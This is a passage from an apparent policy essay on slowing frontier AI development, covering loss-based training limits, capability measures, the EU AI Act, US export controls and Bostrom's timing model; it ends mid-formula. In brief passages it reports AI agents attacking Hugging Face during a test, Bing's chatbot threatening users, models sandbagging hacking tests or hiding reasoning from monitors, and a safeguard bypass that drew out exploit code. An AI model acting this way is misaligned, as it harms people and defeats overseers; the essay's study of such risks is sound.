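The US government had shown little interest in slowing development. In September, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, and their governments set up a channel for reporting incidents. But Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports. The agreement could help both countries respond to an escaped agent without delaying the next training run.

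OpenAI argued in its October paper that pacing would require the laboratories to act jointly and governments to change the laboratories' incentives and help with monitoring. It promised concrete proposals soon. A month later, Pachocki suggested something the laboratories could measure.

### Prediction as a measure of ability

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that the techniques developers apply afterwards mainly harness it. If so, people can track AI progress by measuring how well models predict.

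A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining loss depends on the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over *N* tokens:

loss = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*

A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. Loss also measures compression, as Pachocki points out. A program that predicts a text well needs less space to store it, because it only has to record where the text differs from its predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to about 1.43 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 to about 1.10.

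OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019. Its published figures start with GPT-3.5 and show how well each model predicts some of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the correct tokens.

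| Point on the curve | Loss | Probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% |

Small changes in loss can accompany large changes in what models can do. Pachocki expects more of these large changes, but does not know which abilities will appear in the last range of loss, and says developers may not be testing for them today. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Loss is therefore useful for tracking general progress but much less useful for forecasting a particular danger, such as the ability to build a biological weapon.

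### How fast the loss is falling

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to data for the 13 models on OpenAI's curve. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times faster.

Only a few models lie on the steep part of the curve. Mowshowitz reports in Don't Worry About the Vase that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may result from how OpenAI measures loss, and that OpenAI admits it has fairly little test data. Mowshowitz doubts that this accounts for the acceleration. METR's rates are good enough for a rough calculation, but not for setting a legal limit to two decimal places.

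The rates also give a sense of what pacing might achieve. Suppose a developer has a model with a loss of 0.76 and wants to reach 0.70.

- At the recent rate, this takes 0.06 ÷ 0.156, or about 0.38 years, which is less than five months.
- At half that rate, it takes about nine months, so researchers gain less than five.
- At the rate from before February 2026, it takes 0.06 ÷ 0.022, or about 2.7 years, so researchers gain a little over two years.

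On these figures, companies would have to give up most of the recent acceleration to gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for before AI reaches the next range of abilities. A modest slowdown would gain months, about as long as one of OpenAI's halts.

### Common limits without a milestone

Pachocki first wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the next range, and how to test the safety cases for them, before anyone uses those models. He then proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Further limits could follow, each with its own milestone.

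Although Pachocki describes this as pacing, it would work as a conditional pause for any developer that reached a limit before the milestone. That developer could not train a base model that predicted better, but could still sell its products, study its current models and perhaps train them further by reward. The rule would not affect developers far from the limit, so they could catch up with the leaders. This partly answers Huxiu's complaint that shared safety rules would lock in the current ranking.

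No milestone has been defined yet. Pachocki gives one example, developing a successor to monitors that read written reasoning, but does not say what the successor must be able to do or who would decide that it worked. He also doesn't set the first limit at a particular loss. The LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the whole passage. When critics raised problems, several OpenAI employees answered that the company had not yet made a specific proposal.

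The example has some merit because researchers can test a monitor, for instance by training a model to sabotage its work and counting how often the monitor detects it. A developer could meet such a condition without explaining everything about the model, whereas a requirement for "understanding" in general might never be met. But researchers would run the tests on models below the limit, and a monitor that reads their activations well might fail on the stronger models that the limit is meant to hold back.

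Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Davidmanheim's post, is more pessimistic. He thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming would be safe, even if it were, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right, a limit at 0.70 would give the leading developer perhaps five months of normal work, followed by either an indefinite delay or a decision to break the agreement. Pachocki might reply, correctly, that a successor monitor is a smaller goal than proof of safety, but that goal would then have to justify crossing a limit he chose because nobody knows what lies beyond it.

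Stein-Perlman also objects that developers would keep improving their algorithms while they waited. A thief who stole the research, or a developer freed from the limit, could then make a sudden jump, as Patel fears would happen with stored computing power. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power or require a delay before companies deploy new models. Davidmanheim goes further than either and would first stop all training until developers agree on the rules. This condition requires agreement rather than understanding, so governments could in principle meet it without any scientific advance.

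### A fair comparison between companies

Loss has one important advantage over the computation limits that Scher and colleagues proposed, which is that it measures the result of training, so a better algorithm doesn't loosen the limit. Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, made this point in support of OpenAI's measure, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

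Comparing losses between companies is harder. Suppose two companies' models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, and the logarithms in the formula add up to −1,200 for each. If the first company's software divides the passage into 1,200 tokens and the second's divides it into 1,500, the models' losses are 1.00 and 0.80 respectively. The second company appears much closer to the limit, although its model predicts no better.

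According to Davidmanheim, this difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to a fixed limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. Engineers can correct for this by dividing by the number of words or characters instead of tokens. OpenAI's employees said this adjustment was not hard. Choosing the text is harder, because a fair comparison requires one that every company can test on and none has trained on. Each company currently measures its models on its own private code.

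### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He thanked Pachocki for sharing data that laboratories rarely reveal, and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

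The most serious is that loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The Japanese site oaoage gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
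| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss as each other, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140.

The table also shows that a limit on loss could block a lower-scoring model while allowing a higher-scoring one. An agreed minimum of 0.90 would have ruled out GPT-4.5, which scores 137, but allowed o3, which scores 149. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in that time came from work done after pretraining, so a limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of it.

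Kaplan's second concern is that companies could manipulate the measured loss. A developer can change it by altering its training data mix or the evaluation format, without changing how capable the model is. Stein-Perlman thinks a developer could easily make a model predict worse while barely reducing the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate manipulation would be simple, but thinks loss is harder to game than most of the alternatives. His point deserves some weight, because a capable model can also fail a test of its hacking skills on purpose, and a base model that has only learned to predict text seems much less likely to do so.

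The third drawback follows from the other two. If developers are barred from improving pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Anthropic warns in its post "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's research on monitoring linked reinforcement learning to models' control over their written reasoning, and better pretraining to reasoning that models never write down. Either kind of progress can weaken the monitoring that Pachocki wants to protect, and it isn't clear which weakens it more for a given gain in capability.

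Kaplan therefore wants to combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others, and Kaplan suggests that embedded evaluators and independent testers check the results. Scrutiny from regulators might also discourage companies from gaming the measures.

This would close the gap shown in the table, but it would also make a limit harder to agree on. A single number makes it clear whether a company has crossed the limit. With three, developers must decide whether a model that exceeds one limit but stays within the others may go ahead, and each company will have a reason to prefer the measure on which it looks safest. The obvious strict rule is to stop when a model reaches any of the limits. Pachocki's phrase "perplexity and other measurements" leaves room for such a rule,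 so the two proposals are closer than their emphasis suggests. Kaplan has not supplied the missing milestone for starting again either, because a better measure of capability only shows when to stop.

### Who measures the pace

The Rupture Brief objects that the laboratories are drafting their own limit, using scores that each measures on its own private code. It adds that neither of OpenAI's two November essays includes an outside check. Pachocki told *MIT Technology Review* in December that "we must establish a stopping point", but under his proposal the companies would choose that point and the public would have little say.

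Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The oversight measure is most relevant to the waiting argument, because it could show whether oversight is keeping up with the amount of work agents do. Anthropic published a first set of figures and plans to let evaluators from several organisations monitor them, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

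METR's November assessment of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic was an early test of such access. METR saw far more than an ordinary outside reviewer would, but it reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it. If people inside the company are that uncertain about how much AI is speeding up their work, a rule that forbids a certain speed will be hard to apply, at least until they have better measurements.

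METR could still share its main conclusions about risk freely. Anthropic's reason for redacting most of the evidence has some merit, since publishing a method that speeds up research could help competitors and defeat the purpose of pacing. OpenAI faced a milder version of the same problem with its loss curve. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

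Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The two have similar access to information, but a bank supervisor works for an authority with legal powers over the bank, while METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. If METR found that development was moving too fast, it could tell the public but could not make Anthropic slow down.

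## Regulation: acting before proof and waiting for proof

Legislators could give outside evaluators the power over AI companies that METR lacks. When they consider doing so, some people urge them to stop companies from releasing a system until somebody understands it, while others urge them not to regulate AI until somebody understands the risk. Both groups want to wait for knowledge, but they disagree about what companies may do in the meantime.

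### The precautionary principle

Lawyers usually discuss such cases under the precautionary principle. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. GDRC's commentary *The Rio Declaration* calls it the first global statement of the precautionary approach.

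This is a weak form of the principle. It takes away one excuse for doing nothing, but governments still have to decide which measures are worth their cost. Strong forms treat uncertainty about a serious harm as sufficient reason to act. One example is the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

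In adopting the weak form of the precautionary principle at Rio, governments rejected the argument that nobody should have to cut pollution until the harm was certain. The strong form, in the Wingspread Statement, is itself an argument for waiting, because a company that wants to do something new must wait until it has shown that this is safe. A legislator can therefore accept the Rio principle and make companies test their models before scientists are sure that the models are dangerous, without also making companies prove that their models are safe.

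### Sunstein's objection and two repairs

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that bans nuclear power because nobody can rule out an accident may end up burning more coal, which also kills people. The principle then forbids both nuclear power and the ban on it. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice new and vivid risks more than familiar ones.

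The Philippine court that stopped Golden Rice made the kind of mistake he describes. It demanded proof that the rice was safe, but not proof that children would be safe without it. Similarly, a government that keeps a model with strong hacking skills off the market hinders attackers, but also the engineers who would use it to find and repair flaws.

Sunstein's objection is decisive against a principle that counts every possible harm. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), defends a narrower one. He uses the *maximin* rule, which compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Followed everywhere, the rule would stop people from ever crossing a road. Gardiner, adapting John Rawls, recommends it only under four conditions:

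1. Decision makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Suppose that releasing a system yields either a gain of 100 or a loss of 10,000, and that withholding it yields a gain of either 60 or 40. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, a loss of 10,000 and a gain of 40, so it favours withholding the system. That is sensible if nobody can say how likely the loss is and people would be content with 40. But if withholding the system could also end in a loss of 10,000, because a careless rival releases a worse one, the worst outcomes are the same and maximin gives no reason to prefer either option.

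*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think it meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence without past data. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should not act on speculative estimates. Gardiner instead treats a lack of probabilities as his first condition for being cautious. Whether it justifies caution depends on his other conditions, which are hard to meet for a halt to AI. Many people care a great deal about the cures and wealth that AI might bring, and Pachocki thinks halting could leave people without defences against other AI systems.

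Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), asks anyone who invokes the principle to specify how serious the harm must be, how good the evidence must be and what measure should follow. His consistency test then requires that the principle not rule out the measure it recommends. One version of the principle is "if there is a plausible scientific account of how an activity could cause a catastrophe, restrict it". This version supports a gradual carbon tax, because there is a plausible account of how warming could cause a catastrophe but hardly one of how such a tax could.

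A halt to AI by one country might fail this test. If a less careful country could plausibly then take the lead and cause a catastrophe, the same principle counts against the halt, and its supporters would have to recommend something else, such as a halt that several countries can verify. A requirement to test models passes more easily, provided the tests are well contained. Tests can themselves cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one.

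Steel's approach answers Sunstein's objection because, once people have specified the harm and the standard of evidence, some options will meet both conditions and others won't. Sunstein accepts a narrow precautionary principle for catastrophes. People can disagree about which accounts of catastrophe are plausible, so they would still have to argue about the evidence when applying this principle.

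### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, turns the weak form of the principle into a procedure. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission and can try to show that its model is an exception. Otherwise it must:

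- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and hacking

The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude measure of danger, but regulators can learn it before anybody has tested the model. They therefore use it to decide which models to examine, which requires much less accuracy than deciding which to ban. The threshold is ten times the level above which Scher and colleagues would make training illegal, and DeepSeek-R1 falls below the threshold. Like any limit on computation, the threshold becomes less strict as algorithms improve, but the Commission can adjust it and can also designate models below it that the Commission considers equally capable.

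Companies can follow the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show they are meeting these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary. Its signatories recognise the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that scientists lack the data to assess fully. They agree to consider how quickly models are improving and spreading when they identify risks. A signatory that lacks data must therefore look further ahead, but it does not have to stop for that reason alone.

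Before putting a model on the market, a signatory has to identify its systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and reassesses the risks. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The condition for release is a limit on risk, and the signatory does not have to explain how the model works.

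This is close to what Anthropic promised in 2023, and the company still writes the criteria for an acceptable risk. But the company must now justify those criteria and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

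The procedure passes Steel's test, since assessing a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe comparable to the one it might prevent. Its timing is a weakness, because under the Code developers should run lighter tests throughout development but need not finish a full assessment until they release the model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before that stage.

### Waiting for standards

That same summer, the EU also accepted companies' argument for waiting. Another part of the AI Act, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026, sets duties for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, businesses were worried about that date because there were too few standards and technical guidelines on how to comply.

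White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU law changing the dates took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Not all the amendments favoured companies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they also banned further uses of AI and expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement.

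Companies did not yet know how to obey the law, and they reasonably wanted to know, since nobody can build a product to an unwritten standard. But the delay lasts at least 16 months, and in the meantime people such as job applicants must do without the protection. The duties for the largest models could start on time partly because developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk and did not need to wait for a finished standard.

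The Commission had first proposed that the high-risk duties begin once the standards were ready, or by a final deadline if they were not. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. This protects the public from an indefinite delay, although the standards could still be unfinished in December 2027. Companies would then have the same argument for another postponement.

### Eighteen days in June

The United States had no comparable law in June 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, quotes this clause in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Ten days after the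 order, the Commerce Department required a licence for two of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos went only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

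Amazon researchers had set off the dispute by finding a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said this could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

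The government never published the criterion it had applied. Its legal ground for the controls was foreign military use. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining the models. But News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) says that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using such a concern to require a licence worldwide. The firm also cannot explain why the government lifted the controls, because the models' underlying abilities had not changed.

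Another possible criterion is that someone had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic objected that this standard would stop almost every new release, because it suspects that no developer can make a model that resists all such attempts. A more workable criterion would be whether the bypass gave users an ability they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is correct, the bypass would not have justified a withdrawal under this standard.

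In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent on 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties also asked what evidence the department had used, whether it had judged other models by the same standard, what would lead it to rescind the order and who would decide.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic’s Mythos but major questions remain* quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for those organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the terms if circumstances changed. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

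By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks more harmless requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about misuse and more help with research. In practice, the condition for lifting the restriction therefore seems to have been that Anthropic block one technique and cooperate more closely. Testers can check whether a technique still works, but only the government can decide how much cooperation is enough.

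A brief halt was defensible on 12 June. Officials had a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards on a model with exceptional hacking skills, and they could reverse the halt if the report proved unimportant. They were also likely to find out whether it was important, since testers could try the same task on other models within days. But the order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it could have excluded some of the researchers best able to investigate. It also ran "until further notice", with no review date. It ended quickly because both sides wanted it to, but the EU's undeclared halt on modified crops had lasted for years on similarly vague terms.

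Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that it had not gone through a review by other departments. He added that companies now knew the government had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the voluntary route.

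OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after officials approved. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. It is sensible to keep some test questions secret, but when the framework itself is secret, a company can learn what it must do only by asking the officials who will judge it.

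Anthropic has proposed part of a public criterion and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. The scale would help officials and companies compare cases, but the proposal includes no score at which a government should withdraw a model.

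### The veto of SB 1047

In December 2024 Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the opposite argument for waiting. Casper and colleagues quote him as saying that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI" compared with those of other computer systems. Under this version, legislation must wait, and critics of AI bear the burden of proof.

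A version of this argument had helped defeat California's SB 1047 that September. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of *critical harm*, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

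Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject the bill, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm from advanced models. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and said California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also said that a threshold based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

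Newsom's complaint about the threshold was a reason to write a different law, and could have supported a broader one, whereas his appeal to evidence was a reason to wait. Lofgren was right that nobody had seen an advanced model cause mass casualties. But the same would have been true if the danger were real and still a few years away, so the observation did little to settle whether it was real. Casper and colleagues draw a comparison with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

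The veto also made the missing evidence harder to obtain. It blocked both the restriction on releasing dangerous models and the audits and incident reports that would have helped the state judge whether the restriction was necessary.

People who want evidence first also have to say how much is enough. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, including Narayanan, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They proposed four milestones, beginning with a classification of the risks and research on how much AI adds to each. Casper and colleagues answer that the milestones are too vague for anyone to tell when they have been met. For example, researchers had already published a large classification of AI risks, and nobody could say whether it met the milestone. Legislators who wait for such a milestone could wait indefinitely,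 just as developers could under the 2025 statement on superintelligence.

### The dilemma of control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why legislators so often feel that it is either too early or too late to act. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which considered dust from unsurfaced roads the most serious problem and could not foresee how cars would reshape cities.

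Collingridge advised people to choose technologies and policies that they could still correct after discovering a mistake. He did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. This is an argument for preserving option value, and it favours a law with a review date over a permanent one. It also favours keeping a model on servers its developer controls rather than publishing its weights, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

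The *International AI Safety Report*, which an international panel chaired by Yoshua Bengio writes for governments, calls a similar problem the *evidence dilemma*. In the 2026 edition, the panel warns that acting early on thin evidence may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried mainly that people would come to depend on a technology, whereas the panel is more concerned that AI systems improve faster than researchers can gather evidence about them. For example, the results of the trial of novices in a biology laboratory came too late for the decision about Claude Opus 4.

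### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that the dilemma is partly avoidable, because some laws make evidence easier to get. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient, for example, is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

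Part of their case is that companies control much of the evidence and have reasons not to share it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers they discover, because an opponent could use the document in court. Unless a law requires companies to record these dangers, waiting may produce less evidence than legislators expect.

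Casper and colleagues list 15 kinds of process rule, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, they judged that the EU had adopted nine of these and part of five others, while the United States had only one fully in place, a national institute to study AI.

An example shows how much such a rule could be worth. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 500, and a strict law passed now would prevent the loss at a cost of 30. Legislators who insist on evidence will pass the law only if somebody first shows that the technology is dangerous. By then people depend on the technology, so the law prevents only 80% of the loss, though it still costs 30. Let *q* be the chance that waiting reveals the danger, if there is one.

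- Acting now costs 30.
- Waiting has an expected cost of 0.1 × [130*q* + 500(1 − *q*)] = 50 − 37*q*.
- If *q* is 0.3, waiting costs 38.9, which is worse than acting now.
- If a reporting rule that costs 1 raises *q* to 0.8, waiting costs 21.4 in total, which is better than acting now.

The reporting rule changes the best choice, although it doesn't directly prevent the harm. But it doesn't always make waiting the better choice. If the possible loss is 2,000, a late law still leaves a loss of 400. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.1 × (30 + 400) = 43 even if legislators are certain to discover the danger, so they should pass the strict law now. People who fear extinction from AI are in roughly this position, because they do not expect a late law to help much.

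Casper and colleagues support their case with the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, where industries called for more research in order to delay regulation. They also note that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. This is a good reason to check who benefits from a call for evidence, but it doesn't show that the call is wrong. Companies that expect to do well under strict rules have interests too. The practical argument about records is better because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

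The two camps have since moved closer together. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and colleagues argued that governments should use policy to generate evidence. They favoured testing before release and monitoring afterwards, more disclosure by companies, and legal protection for outside researchers who look for flaws. Narayanan was again a co-author. People who doubt forecasts of catastrophe can support such rules as readily as people who believe them, because both groups expect the evidence to prove them right.

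California took this approach after the veto. Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes to lead a study of how the state should regulate frontier models. All three had co-written the *Science* article. Their study recommended more transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

The new law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when they release a new model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.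 But the law doesn't let the state stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, which SB 1047 would have allowed.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious risks but did not know what form they would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency rules first, including SB 53, so that legislators could later use the evidence to write more precise rules. Amodei cites Collingridge's dilemma as part of the problem.

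By June 2026 Amodei thought it was time for stricter rules, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models posed real risks to cybersecurity. He proposed compulsory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model whose risks were unacceptable, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, but the law would have to guard against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Legislators would still have to define an unacceptable risk, but companies would know in advance which dangers the law covered and who would test for them. Anthropic had neither piece of information when Lutnick's letter arrived a few days after the proposal.

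Amodei admits that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology, but he applies the same reasoning to the next stage. He writes that the most powerful systems may soon resemble material for nuclear weapons more than aircraft, but that legislators should not "get ahead of" themselves by passing rules for that now, and should instead prepare to respond faster. Whether that is wise depends on how much harm a late law could still prevent. A regulator can ground a type of aircraft after its first crash, but a law passed after a model has escaped its developer's control may have little effect.

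## Bostrom's calculation of how long to wait

Most of the proposals so far would have people wait until they meet some condition. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) instead asks how many years of waiting would do more good than harm. His answer surprised many readers because his earlier work had helped make extinction from AI a serious academic subject. In most of the cases he considers, developers should wait a few years at most, and in some they should launch immediately despite a high risk of killing everyone.

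The calculation counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view. Bostrom leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette, because people who decline to play are safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

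### The simplest model

Suppose developers must launch superintelligence either now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of just over 30. Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average.

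If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The limit on acceptable risk is so high because people would be risking their remaining years for a chance at 35 times as many. The model also adds up individual lives, so it counts the death of everyone at once as no worse than the same number of separate early deaths. The limit would be much lower, at 33%, if superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60.

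### Letting the risk fall

In the next model, developers can wait while researchers make the system safer. During the wait, people face an ordinary risk of death, *m*₀, of 1/40 a year. After a successful launch, the risk, *m*₁, is 1/1,400 a year. The chance of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and shrinks by a fixed proportion each year, so after *t* years it is *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*). If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

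Expected remaining life is then

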